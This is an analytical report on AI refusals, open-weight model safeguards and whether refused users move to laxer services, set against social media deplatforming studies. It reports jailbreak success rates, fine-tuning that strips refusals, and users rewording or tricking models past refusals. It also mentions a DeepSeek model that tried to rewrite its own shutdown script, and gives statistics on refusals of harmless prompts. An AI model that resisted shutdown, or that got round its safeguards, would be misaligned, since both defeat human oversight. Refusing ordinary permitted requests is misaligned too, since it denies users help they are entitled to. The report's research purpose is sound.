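OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused nearly everything, so ADL left it out of most results. Among the other open models, the highest and lowest scorers both came from large technology companies, and Microsoft's Phi-4 scored higher than the closed GPT-5.

The open models gave harmful answers to the synagogue prompt 44% of the time and to a prompt about untraceable guns and silencers 68% of the time. Most of the addresses in the synagogue answers were wrong. The scores are rough because ADL's software looked for words such as "weapon" and "racist", which can also appear in an answer that condemns violence or racism. ADL's staff reviewed some responses, and ADL describes the study as exploratory.

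The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has tested Chinese open-weight models. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The American models included gpt-oss, which is also open-weight, so publishing the weights probably doesn't explain the gap. The announcement also quoted the Secretary of Commerce praising American AI and calling reliance on foreign AI dangerous, which is a reason to look closely at how CAISI made its comparisons.

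CAISI's later tests found stricter behavior in some areas. GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). But it refused none of the 10 tasks that involved developing working attacks on software but had no openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models and more often than American ones.

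CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai may add to its service, but tested the American models with their public filters on. The GLM-5.2 results fairly represent what someone who downloads the model gets, but the comparison can't show whether Z.ai trained its model less strictly than its American rivals trained theirs.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 refused nearly all the protein-design prompts in RefusalBench. But in July 2026, British and American government testers found that the safeguards of its successor, Kimi K3, did not stop the model from attempting offensive cyber operations (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of 10 attempts.

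A developer's political rules can also remain in the weights it releases. CAISI found that an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, matched about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese, compared with 7% in English.

Open-weight models are not all permissive when released. They differ from closed models mainly in that anyone with the skill can change a copy after release, and nobody can recall it.

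### OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that attackers could retrain the models and that it would then be unable to add safeguards or withdraw access. It examined whether an attacker could make the larger model highly capable at helping with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology.

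In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI played the role of an attacker, assumed to be an expert team with at least $1 million worth of computing. They found that further training could bring an open-weight model's refusals of unsafe prompts close to zero while preserving its general abilities. They then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks.

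The altered model generally performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged below its threshold for high capability. In biology it matched or slightly outperformed open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to biological risk, and wrote that their findings "contributed to our decision" to release the model. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group agreed that the altered model stayed below the threshold.

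The comparison was stricter on gpt-oss than on its rivals, which Wallace and colleagues did not retrain in the same way. The weakness is in the standard, because small increases in danger can add up to a large one if each developer may release a model slightly more dangerous than the best one already available. OpenAI's fixed threshold limits this if the company keeps to it.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data is a safeguard that might still work after users modify the model. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's data and roughly halved its use of several other biology datasets. But in tests, the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, for which OpenAI had made no such reduction. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites more encouraging evidence for data filtering, but still considers safeguards for open-weight models immature.

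OpenAI justified the release on grounds of safety, not reputation, but a model that refuses nearly everything by default also suits a company that wants to protect its brand. Anyone who tests OpenAI's original model sees refusals, and a scandal over an altered copy would probably be linked to someone else first.

### Other developers with something to lose

According to 10a Labs, roughly 70% of the altered models and copies derive from models by Meta, Google or Alibaba. These companies have a lot to lose from reputational damage, but they still published weights that others could alter to remove safeguards. Much of their share is due to their models' popularity, since people alter the models they already use.

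These companies mostly keep their discussions of reputation before a release private, but their conduct offers some clues. Google releases the weights of Gemma but not those of Gemini. The separate name helps keep an embarrassing Gemma answer from reflecting on Google's main chatbot, though the ADL still named Google in its findings. Alibaba rents out computing power and Nvidia sells AI chips, so both can profit when businesses run free models. Refusing many requests would make those models less useful to the businesses they hope to attract.

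DeepSeek has less to lose outside AI, but it tightened its release rules in December 2026. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company now approves downloadable weights separately from its own website and API, and tests them without the filters its service uses. The rules cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

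If a model is weaker than the best existing open model in one of these areas, DeepSeek can release it under standard procedures. A model that matches or beats the best open model needs further analysis, safeguards and approval from an ethics committee. If it reaches the level of the leading closed models, DeepSeek must also document a safety margin below its limits. This approach has the same weakness as OpenAI's comparison with existing models. It also relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

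The policy appeared about a week after the safety organization Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and 12% with them. Bad publicity may have hastened the policy, although DeepSeek is unlikely to have written such a framework in a week. Either way, DeepSeek chose to take responsibility for a version of its model that it would not be running.

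### The case for open weights

Supporters of open weights argue that safeguards on hosted services have drawbacks, and that many people have good reasons to avoid these services. A hospital may be unable to send patient records to an outside company. A bank can adapt an open model to summarize regulatory filings without sharing them. OpenAI made a similar argument for gpt-oss, citing the importance of privacy and cost in global health. The larger gpt-oss model nearly matched o3 on a test of realistic health conversations.

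Researchers can study an open model's internal workings and repeat an experiment on the same version, whereas a company can change or withdraw a hosted model at any time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists safety research and the decentralization of power among the benefits of open weights. DeepSeek adds that people who defend computer networks can run the models on their own machines.

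Removing safeguards can also serve lawful speech. In 2025 the American search company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the Chinese government censors. Someone who wants to satirize a government can use an open model when a hosted one declines, as the models in the Oversight Board's test often did. A novelist writing a sex scene or a scientist designing a harmless protein may need an open model for the same reason.

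10a Labs classified 25% of 1,643 apps built on altered models as explicitly malicious and the other 75% as ambiguous. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37%. These percentages are based on the number of apps, not how much people use them, so they don't measure how much of the activity is harmful.

The argument is weakest for images of real people and children. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* states that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. A company that hosts a model can ban a user who makes such images, but a developer can't cut off someone who has downloaded the model. This lack of control also protects users such as dissidents and hospitals if the developer changes its rules or gives in to a government.

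## What users do when a model refuses

When a model refuses a request, the user can rephrase it, give up, take that one request to another service, or stop using the original service for good.

Only the last two reactions can produce displacement, and only if the other service has weaker safeguards. If rephrasing works, the safeguard has failed and the user has stayed with the same service. If the user gives up, the refusal has either prevented some harm or denied someone a legitimate answer. The table shows which reactions can be detected with the available evidence.

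| Evidence | Rephrase | Give up | Use another service once | Leave for good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Votes between two answers | No | No | No | No |
| Conversation logs from one service | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Surveys of users so far | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Usage data from a marketplace for models | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Ratings, traffic and forum membership after a service tightens | No | No | No | Partly |

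The evidence is best on the first two reactions, which matter least for displacement.

### A refusal next to an answer

On the website Chatbot Arena, a user writes a prompt, reads answers from two models, and picks the better one or declares a tie. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analyzes 49,938 of these comparisons, each with a single prompt. Pasch labeled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a classifier on them to label the rest. The classifier separated ethical refusals, made on grounds such as safety or law, from technical refusals, made because the model lacks something it needs, such as live data.

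Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons, and most of the rest were losses or ties. Technical refusals won 16% and ethical refusals 8%. When the other model gave an ordinary answer, ethical refusals won 4% of the time.

Users were slightly more forgiving when the request was plainly harmful. Ethical refusals won 11% of the time on prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged and 7% on the rest. They won 15% of the time on prompts about illegal activity. But 70% of ethical refusals were to prompts the tool did not flag, including jokes and questions about cheating in video games.

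Answers that raised an ethical concern but still helped won 38% of the time overall and 27% of the time against ordinary answers. The overall figure is higher because some of these answers were compared with refusals. A company can therefore avoid much of the penalty by helping with caveats, as Gemini often did in the biology test.

These votes show which answer people prefer when both are on the screen. In ordinary use, a user who gets a refusal has to look for another answer, and many may not bother.

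### Whether the user sends another message

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, found that users of Koala-13B, an early open-weight model, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer. The gap was only about 3 points once Kireyev adjusted for what users had asked, because people who write risky prompts tend to stop sooner whatever the model does.

The method, Refusal Aversion in the Wild, relies on the randomness in how models write. A model chooses its words partly by chance, so it may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer the same prompt in another. It works in five steps:

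1. Collect real conversations with one model, and keep those whose first message gets more than a minimal risk score from a moderation tool.
2. Have an AI judge mark whether the model's first reply was a refusal, and record whether the user sent another message.
3. Convert each first message into 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning, so that a program can recognize messages that ask for nearly the same thing.
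4. Train a program to predict, from those numbers and the risk score, how likely the model was to refuse and how likely the user was to continue after an answer.
5. Compare what users did after refusals with the prediction, and use similar conversations in which the model answered to correct the prediction's errors.

The result is an estimate of this difference:

effect = share of refused users who continued − share of them who would have continued after an answer

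One of Kireyev's examples is a request to GPT-4 Turbo for an episode based on the Disney film *Encanto*, in which one character hypnotizes another into acting like a dog. Ten conversations began with this exact message, and the model refused nine times and complied once. After one of the refusals, the user sent nothing more, although the program had predicted a 29% chance of another message if the model had complied. That conversation adds 0.29 to the estimated loss. The user who got the episode also stopped, despite a predicted 37% chance of continuing, which subtracts about 0.37. Adding up the contributions of all 36,410 conversations in the sample and dividing by the 5,943 refusals gives a loss of 13.4 percentage points.

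Kireyev applied the method to 15 models in two public collections of conversations. One came from a research demo in 2023, and the other from a free chatbot that ran OpenAI's models between 2023 and July 2025. Some models appeared in two samples, so there were 19 estimates. Of the 13 that were precise enough to interpret, seven showed a significant loss and six showed no clear effect. The table gives all seven losses and two of the others.

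| Model | Sample | Change in share who continued (points) | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Free chatbot, risky prompts | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | Free chatbot, risky prompts | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33B | Research demo | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | Free chatbot, risky prompts | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
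| GPT-4o | Free chatbot, general traffic | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13B | Research demo | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o | Free chatbot, risky prompts | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Free chatbot, risky prompts | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Free chatbot, risky prompts | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

Many users would have stopped even after an answer, so the losses from refusals are larger when measured against only the users who would have continued. Kireyev's figures imply that refusals reduced that group by 24% to 51% in the seven significant cases.

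Both GPT-4o results come from the same version of the model on the same site, so how users react to a refusal depends partly on who they are and what they ask. A company can't assume that its own users would react the same way.

Continuing a conversation after a refusal doesn't show that the user is satisfied, either. Kireyev had an AI judge sort 3,046 messages that users sent after a refusal. Of the non-empty messages, 58% repeated or reworded the request, and another 20% tried to pressure or trick the model into complying. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 41% of the follow-up messages were empty, which made the model try again. In a spot check, it often then produced what it had just refused. These users got past the refusal easily and did not need another service.

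In the GPT-4 Turbo sample from November 2023, 93% of conversations came from an internet address that appeared more than once, and some users pasted the same prompt into a new conversation after a refusal. The method measures only whether the first conversation continued, so it counts these users as having given up.

The method also assumes that nothing apart from the prompt's content and risk affected both the refusal and the user's next step. When Kireyev used a different AI judge to identify refusals, the large losses for GPT-4 remained, but the loss for Vicuna-13B was no longer significant.

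The method works worst on the strictest models, which matter most to the claim about cautious companies. If a model refuses a prompt every time, there are no answers to compare. Llama 2 13B refused 68% of the risky prompts, which left too few comparable answers for a precise estimate.

These models are all old by the standards of late 2026, and their users were mostly enthusiasts and testers. The logs also don't record where users went after closing the page. Kireyev cites a 2020 study of a banking chatbot in which about 45% of the users who abandoned it for good did so after a single failed exchange. That figure covers only people who left, so it isn't the probability that a failed exchange makes someone leave. Bank customers can also phone the bank instead of using its chatbot.

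### A second assistant for one request

People who already use several assistants can easily take a single request elsewhere. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users in June 2026. Four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% relied on different assistants for different kinds of task.

Awan, Munaf and Noor (*Beyond Benchmarks*, 2026) found in late 2025 that 82.4% of 170 users had used at least two assistants in the previous six months. They recruited mainly through technology forums, where people are likely to try new products, so Zou's sample is the better guide to ordinary users.

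Refusals are one plausible reason to keep a second assistant. When Awan and colleagues asked what frustrated people most, 15% of the 170 answers concerned censorship, including refusals of legitimate requests. Only made-up facts were a more common complaint, at 22%. The survey's 26 Grok users were the only group to rate content policy as their most important reason for choosing an assistant.

But people moved to Claude even though complaints about censorship were aimed especially at Claude and ChatGPT. Fourteen respondents had switched to Claude as their main assistant, compared with six to Grok. These numbers are tiny, but they suggest that people also choose an assistant for the quality of its answers.

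In Zou's figures, about 20% of users had used Grok in the past month, but fewer than 2% used it as their main assistant. Meta AI, which has no reputation for permissiveness, had almost the same pattern, at about 20% and 0.6%, so the Grok figures are weak evidence that people use it for requests other assistants decline. Both assistants are built into social networks, which would explain occasional use without any refusals. Neither survey covered what people did the last time an assistant refused a request.

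### Role-play on OpenRouter

OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, lets customers switch models from one request to the next. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyzes more than 100 trillion tokens of use there (a token is a word or part of a word). About 52% of the tokens that open-weight models processed were for role-play, and 15% to 20% were for programming. The role-play category covers games and conversations with invented characters as well as adult content.

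Closed models handled about 70% of role-play tokens in May 2025 but 42% by late 2025. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that open models attract this use partly because they have fewer content filters. If so, filters on closed models would have shifted a large amount of role-play to open ones.

The data fit other explanations equally well. Open models are often cheaper, and several strong ones came out that year. Their use on OpenRouter rose when major new models appeared, and the investor Tomasz Tunguz described the same pattern in 2026. Closed models could also have lost share without losing any users, if people who had never used them for role-play began using open models. Because the figures are token counts, a small number of people who play for hours can outweigh many casual users.

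Aubakirova and colleagues could not read the conversations and relied on an automatic classifier that had sorted about 0.25% of them by subject, so they couldn't tell whether users switched models after a refusal. OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm and an investor in OpenRouter, produced the study together, and both gain if developers want access to many models. OpenRouter could run a better test by checking whether accounts more often change models in the few minutes after a refusal than in the few minutes after an answer.

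### When a service tightens its rules

People have the most reason to leave permanently when a service they like suddenly becomes stricter. Four companies made such a change between 2021 and 2025, and in each case users could switch to another service.

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game in which a model writes the story. Latitude, the startup that developed it, used OpenAI's GPT-3. In April 2021, after OpenAI raised concerns about sexual stories involving children, Latitude introduced a filter without telling players. The filter also blocked innocent phrases, including a mention of an eight-year-old laptop, and players learned that staff might review their private stories.

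According to Utah Business' *Latitude Games AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI generated content*, AI Dungeon's rating on Google's app store fell from a high of 4.8 to 2.6. Within days, more than 6,000 people joined the Discord group of NovelAI, a rival built on an open model that OpenAI didn't control. Other players moved to KoboldAI, a free program that runs on their own computers.

The 6,000 new members show interest in NovelAI, but they don't tell us how many people left AI Dungeon. NovelAI had not yet released even a test version, so nobody could have switched to it. AI Dungeon had passed 1 million players early in 2020, and 6,000 is less than 1% of that. The rating is even weaker evidence because players organized to lower it. Much of the anger was about privacy, so even a full count of departures would not show how many people left because of refusals.

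The technology blog Techdirt reported that Latitude reached a new arrangement with OpenAI in August 2021. Under it, when a player's text triggered OpenAI's filter, the game passed the request to one of Latitude's own models instead of stopping. Since the request changed models within the same app, neither a survey of players nor a count of visitors would detect this kind of displacement.

In November 2022, Stability AI, a British startup, released version 2.0 of Stable Diffusion, its open-weight image generator, after removing most nudity from the training images. Many users complained, and within two weeks the company released version 2.1, trained on less aggressively filtered images.

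Users who disliked the change could keep version 1.5, which they had already downloaded, and it long remained a popular base for altered models. Version 2.0 also had a new component for interpreting prompts, which made old prompts work less well and artists' names less effective. The continued use of version 1.5 is therefore good evidence that people can avoid a stricter open-weight release, but it doesn't show how many did so because of the nudity filter.

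Some users of Replika, an AI companion app, had come to regard their companion as a romantic partner. In early February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the app's developer, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of risks to children. That month Luka removed erotic role-play worldwide. Many users described their grief on Reddit, where moderators posted suicide prevention contacts.

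In March, Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before February. That suggests it took existing customers' anger seriously, but we can't tell from forum posts how many had canceled or moved to another companion app. People with strong feelings post the most, and some of the most attached users may be the least likely to leave. A Replika user who leaves loses the companion and their shared history, while a ChatGPT user who is refused can ask Claude the same question in seconds.

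Character.AI's November 2025 ban on open-ended chat for under-18s is the most recent case and the one most directly aimed at a group of users. The analytics firm Similarweb estimated that the website had about 184 million visits a month around the time the ban began (cited in Jones, *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*).

Even a good estimate of visits after the ban might reveal little. Minors were less than 10% of users, so if they visited as often as adults and all of them left, visits would fall by at most about 18 million a month. A drop that size would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. Similarweb (2025) also lists the websites most similar to Character.AI, but similarity is not evidence that anyone moved between them.

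*Character AI is closing the door on under 18 users* (Dataconomy, 2025) reports that use by minors had already fallen noticeably after Character.AI introduced earlier safeguards, such as limits on romantic conversation. Some of those teenagers may have moved to a less restrictive app, and others may have stopped using companion chatbots. The company's figures would also have counted a teenager who opened a new account with a false date of birth as a minor who left and an adult who joined.

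## What social media bans did to users and to harm

Nobody has a good count of where users go after a chatbot refuses their requests, but researchers have tracked people who lost their accounts or forums on Reddit and Twitter. From about 2015, the large social networks removed more hateful and sexual content, while smaller rivals such as Voat, Gab and Parler welcomed people who had broken the larger networks' rules. This research measures displacement better than anything available for AI, although a ban from a social network differs from a chatbot's refusal in ways that affect what people do next.

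### Why large platforms tightened

Advertisers have power over social networks because their ads appear next to whatever users post. In 2018 many brands left YouTube over offensive videos, an episode known as the "Adpocalypse". YouTube tightened its rules, and some video makers then put more of their effort into Patreon, a site where fans pay them directly.

*Content moderation and advertising in social media platforms* (Madio and Quinn, 2024) models the choice such a platform faces. Advertisers gain when more people see their ads and lose when the ads appear near unsafe content. Stricter rules reduce that loss but drive away people who enjoy the content. If users like the content a lot and it does little harm to advertisers' reputations, the platform earns most by not moderating at all. In an extension with two similar platforms, fiercer competition for users tends to make the rules laxer.

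Press coverage often starts the pressure. In 2011 Reddit closed a forum for sexualized pictures of teenage girls soon after CNN reported on it.

App stores can act faster than advertisers. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Apple and Google removed Parler's app. Apple allowed it back in May, after Parler had strengthened its moderation. But Parler hid posts it labeled as hate only in the iPhone app, the one way of reaching Parler that Apple controlled. People using its website could still click through to them.

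### Why small platforms offered looser rules

A new social network can't match Twitter's number of users, so looser rules are one of the few advantages it can offer. Gab described itself as a "free speech" platform (ADL, *When Twitter Bans Extremists, GAB Puts Out the Welcome Mat*, 2019). Parler, which launched in 2018, advertised minimal rules and attracted people whom other networks had censored or banned (*Temporal Analysis of Misinformation on Parler*, 2023).

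Until June 2019, Parler's users wrote fewer than 10,000 posts and comments a week. When Twitter began to flag President Trump's posts about the George Floyd protests in 2020, Parler launched a campaign called "Twexit" to persuade people to switch (*An Early Look at the Parler Online Social Network*, 2021). By January 2021, it had about 2.3 million daily users. Parler had little exposed value when it chose its rules and much to gain from being different, so its choice was consistent with the rule for when to loosen a model.

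### How the source of revenue affects strictness

In *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies*, Liu, Yildirim and Zhang (2022) present a model in which advertising and subscription revenue lead to different rules. They rank users from 0 to 1 by how extreme their posts are. They assume that extreme users enjoy posting the most and that everyone dislikes reading posts more extreme than their own.

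Suppose reading is worth 0.32 to each user before any unpleasantness, and posting is worth 0.2 to the most extreme user and proportionally less to the others. These values are invented, but the results follow from the model's formulas. Without moderation, the mildest 43% of potential users stay away. If the platform removes every post above 0.8 in extremeness, it loses the most extreme 20% but gains all the mild users, so its audience grows from 57% to 80% of potential users. An advertising platform stops there, because stricter rules would drive people away without attracting anyone new.

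A subscription platform would remove everything above about 0.46. With a cutoff of 0.8, the mildest users barely find the site worth using for free, so they wouldn't pay for it. With the stricter cutoff, 46% of potential users join at a fee of about 0.21. Without moderation, the most profitable fee is about 0.24, but only 26% join. However, a subscription platform is also more likely than an advertising one to not moderate at all, because its fee keeps mild users out and the remaining users are harder to offend.

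Liu and colleagues checked these predictions against the written policies of 103 platforms. Only two did not moderate, and both relied mainly on subscriptions. Among the rest, platforms funded by advertising tended to have less restrictive policies. That fits the model, but written policies don't show how strictly a platform enforces them.

The model assumes that users see each other's posts. Its prediction that subscription-funded platforms will be either very strict or unmoderated therefore doesn't carry over to OpenAI and Anthropic, even though most of their revenue comes from subscriptions and business customers. A ChatGPT subscriber never reads a stranger's erotic chat, so refusing to write it doesn't make the product more pleasant for anyone else. A chatbot company lacks the model's main commercial reason for removing content, so reputation, the law and pressure from business partners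 have to explain more of its restrictions than they do for a social network.

### Four studies of bans

*You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) examined Reddit's closure of two hate forums in 2015. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) compared two other forums before and after they moved from Reddit to websites that their members had set up. *Understanding the Effect of Deplatforming on Social Networks* (Ali, Saeed and colleagues, 2021) searched Gab for people whom Twitter or Reddit had suspended. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) measured how often Parler's users visited similar sites when Parler went offline in 2021.

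Toxicity in the table means how hateful or abusive the posts were, as judged by software or a list of words.

| Study | Share who moved | Change in activity | Change in toxicity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chandrasekharan and colleagues: r/fatpeoplehate and r/CoonTown | 1,536 r/fatpeoplehate usernames also appeared on Voat | 21% and 19% stopped posting on Reddit, against 10% and 16% of similar users | Hate words fell by 91% and 81% among those who stayed on Reddit |
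| Horta Ribeiro and colleagues: r/The_Donald and r/Incels | At least 11% and 1.6% | 52% and 87% fewer people posted | Rose for r/The_Donald, no clear change for r/Incels |
| Ali and colleagues: suspended users on Gab | Unknown | Posts per day rose | Rose for former Reddit users, mixed for former Twitter users |
| Horta Ribeiro and colleagues: Parler | Unknown, but visits to similar sites rose | No clear change in visits to fringe sites overall | Not measured |

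### Reddit's 2015 bans

The forum r/fatpeoplehate, which had over 150,000 subscribers, mocked overweight people, and r/CoonTown was violently racist. Chandrasekharan and colleagues matched everyone who had posted at least five times in either forum with a Reddit user of similar account age, popularity and activity. Comparing the two groups separates the effect of the ban from the normal rate at which people leave Reddit. About 11% of r/fatpeoplehate's regular posters and 4% of r/CoonTown's seem to have stopped posting because of the ban.

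Most users of the banned forums stayed on Reddit and used far fewer hate words. The other forums they joined did not become significantly more hateful. The size of the fall in hate words depends on the word list. With a broader list that included terms such as "IQ" and "welfare", the fall was 82% for r/fatpeoplehate users and 59% for r/CoonTown users. Both lists came from the banned forums' own vocabulary, so they would miss any new slang adopted later.

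Chandrasekharan and colleagues concluded that the ban worked for Reddit but made some of these users "someone else's problem". The 1,536 matching usernames found on Voat equal about 7% of r/fatpeoplehate's regular posters. Some of those names may belong to different people on the two sites, and other users may have moved to Voat under new names.

*Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Voat's version of r/fatpeoplehate had 180 posts and comments in the 90 days before Reddit's ban and 46,750 in the 90 days after. The Reddit forum had been producing nearly 680,000 every 90 days, so only about 7% of the old volume reappeared on Voat. The comparison is rough because the Voat data may omit some replies and users could also go elsewhere. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* found that people who moved also posted less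 on Voat than they had on Reddit.

The newcomers still changed Voat for people who had nothing to do with the banned forums. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues, 2025) covers six general-interest communities there, on subjects such as gaming, technology and funny pictures. Toxicity in them doubled over a series of four Reddit bans. In most months, fewer than 5% of the newcomers became central members, but they changed the tone by their numbers, making up 60% to 80% of active users in most periods. Tomašević and colleagues counted anyone who arrived after a ban as a newcomer, so some of them had probably never been in a banned forum.

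### Two forums with their own websites

r/The_Donald was a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels was for men who blamed women for their lack of a sex life. Members of both prepared for trouble. r/The_Donald's moderators set up a backup site in 2019 and promoted it at the top of the forum, and most of the community moved there when Reddit stopped most members from posting in February 2020. Reddit banned r/Incels in November 2017, and its members organized their move in Discord channels.

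The shares in the table, 11% and 1.6%, count only people who kept the same username, so the true shares are higher. In the 120 days after the move, 38,510 people posted in the Trump forum, down from 80,002 in the 120 days before. In the incel forum, the number fell from 18,088 to 2,270. Fewer new people joined either forum once Reddit users could no longer come across it.

The effect on the amount of content is less clear. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues estimate that when the forums moved, daily posts dropped by 55% of their earlier average for the Trump forum and 73% for the incel forum. Activity then grew, and over the full 120 days the Trump site had only about 10% fewer posts and comments than its Reddit forum had, while the incel site had about 15% more. The George Floyd protests probably added to the Trump site's total.

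A much smaller group was therefore writing nearly as much as before. These people had already been among the heaviest posters on Reddit, and the ban did not make them write more. Those who kept their usernames typically posted about 43% less on the Trump site and 31% less on the incel site than they had on Reddit.

Among Trump forum posts that mentioned favorite targets, such as "leftists", the share that were highly toxic rose by 42%, or 0.9 percentage points. Toxicity also rose by about a third among people who had written toxic posts on both sites, so the departure of milder members can't fully explain the increase. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues think the absence of Reddit's moderators may have contributed. They found no clear increase for the incel forum, so a ban may make a community more extreme but doesn't always do so.

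### Individual users on Gab

Ali and colleagues took the names of 322,397 Gab accounts, looked for suspended accounts with the same names on Twitter and Reddit, and trained a program to judge whether both belonged to the same person. This method can't measure what share of suspended users moved to Gab, because people who went elsewhere or gave up social media never enter the sample. But 59% of the former Twitter users whose timing could be checked, and 76% of the former Reddit users, opened their Gab account only after their last activity on the old platform.

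Users who moved to Gab after being banned from Reddit or Twitter posted more often there. Former Reddit users became more toxic. About 60% of the former Twitter users became slightly less toxic, while 20% became much more toxic. But the former Twitter users' average follower count fell from 7,764 on Twitter to 167 on Gab.

Results from Gettr, another network with loose rules, are similar. *No Easy Way Out* (2023) cites evidence that people whom Twitter had banned were more active there, and *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023) points out that a banned user depends entirely on such sites. For well-known people, losing a large platform seems to outweigh this extra activity. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) reports that attention to banned influencers fell across the internet, not only on the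 platform that banned them.

### Parler's removal

On 11 January 2021, Amazon stopped hosting Parler, and the site stayed offline for about six weeks. The researchers used data from Nielsen, which pays people to let it track their devices. They compared 344 Parler users with 652 similar people who had visited other fringe sites, such as Gab and Rumble, but had spent little or no time on Parler.

Parler's shutdown reduced the chance that its users would visit the site on a given day by 7.4 percentage points on computers and 17.6 points on phones. Their chance of visiting another fringe site rose by 10.9 points on computers and 15.9 points on phones. Overall use of fringe sites, including Parler, did not change significantly.

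This is the strongest evidence of displacement in the four studies, because the tracking covered many destinations and included people who only read posts. But the weeks after the Capitol attack were unusual, and a modest fall might not show up in a sample this small. The study also counted visits, so it can't show whether people saw more or less harmful content on the other sites.

After Parler returned with stricter rules, posts by existing users became less toxic, according to *Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023). The same users shared more links to questionable sources, and some other users had moved to rival sites.

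### Tumblr's ban on adult content

Most of these bans targeted hatred, but in December 2018 Tumblr, a blogging site with a large audience for erotic art and stories, banned nearly all sexual images. Apple had removed Tumblr's app from its store the month before, after child abuse images got past the site's filters. The ban covered much more than child abuse images, and the software that enforced it also flagged many harmless pictures.

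Similarweb estimated that visits to Tumblr fell 29%, from 521 million in December 2018 to 370 million in February 2019. February has fewer days, so the fall in daily visits was about 21%. December's total may also include extra visits by people saving their blogs before the deadline. The figures don't show whether those who left went to Twitter, which allowed pornography, moved to smaller sites, or stopped looking for it.

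In August 2019 Verizon sold Tumblr, reportedly for less than $3 million. Yahoo had paid $1.1 billion for it in 2013. The ban can't explain most of that loss, since Yahoo had written off much of the purchase price by 2016. Still, the fall in Tumblr's traffic is larger than any measured so far after an AI service tightened its rules. Tumblr allowed nudity again in 2022, but not explicit sex.

### X and Meta loosen their rules

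Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, cut its moderation staff, restored many banned accounts and later renamed it X. The advertising agency GroupM classified it as a "high-risk platform", and brands such as Balenciaga left Twitter or paused their ads. In July 2023 Musk said that advertising revenue had fallen by about half.

The research firm Emarketer forecast in March 2025 that X's advertising revenue would grow by 16.5% that year, to $2.26 billion, its first increase since Elon Musk bought the company. That would still be only about half of its 2021 advertising revenue. X had sued a group of advertisers in 2024 over an alleged boycott, and Emarketer suggested that some companies bought ads to avoid legal or financial trouble. Some of the recovery may therefore have had little to do with how safe advertisers thought X was.

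Only 2.26% of Twitter users who moved to Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, gave up Twitter completely, according to an analysis cited in *Reputation Transfer in the Twitter Diaspora* (2024). Bluesky later attracted more people and had over 20 million accounts by November 2024. Looser rules can drive users away too, although Musk's politics and the US election were at least as likely a cause of Bluesky's growth as X's rules.

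Hickey, Fessler and colleagues reported in *PLOS ONE* in 2025 that the weekly rate of hate speech on Twitter was about 50% higher after Musk bought the company than in the months before, and that likes on hateful posts had doubled. The higher rate lasted until at least May 2023. The increase began shortly before Musk took over, and the researchers did not attribute it to any particular policy.

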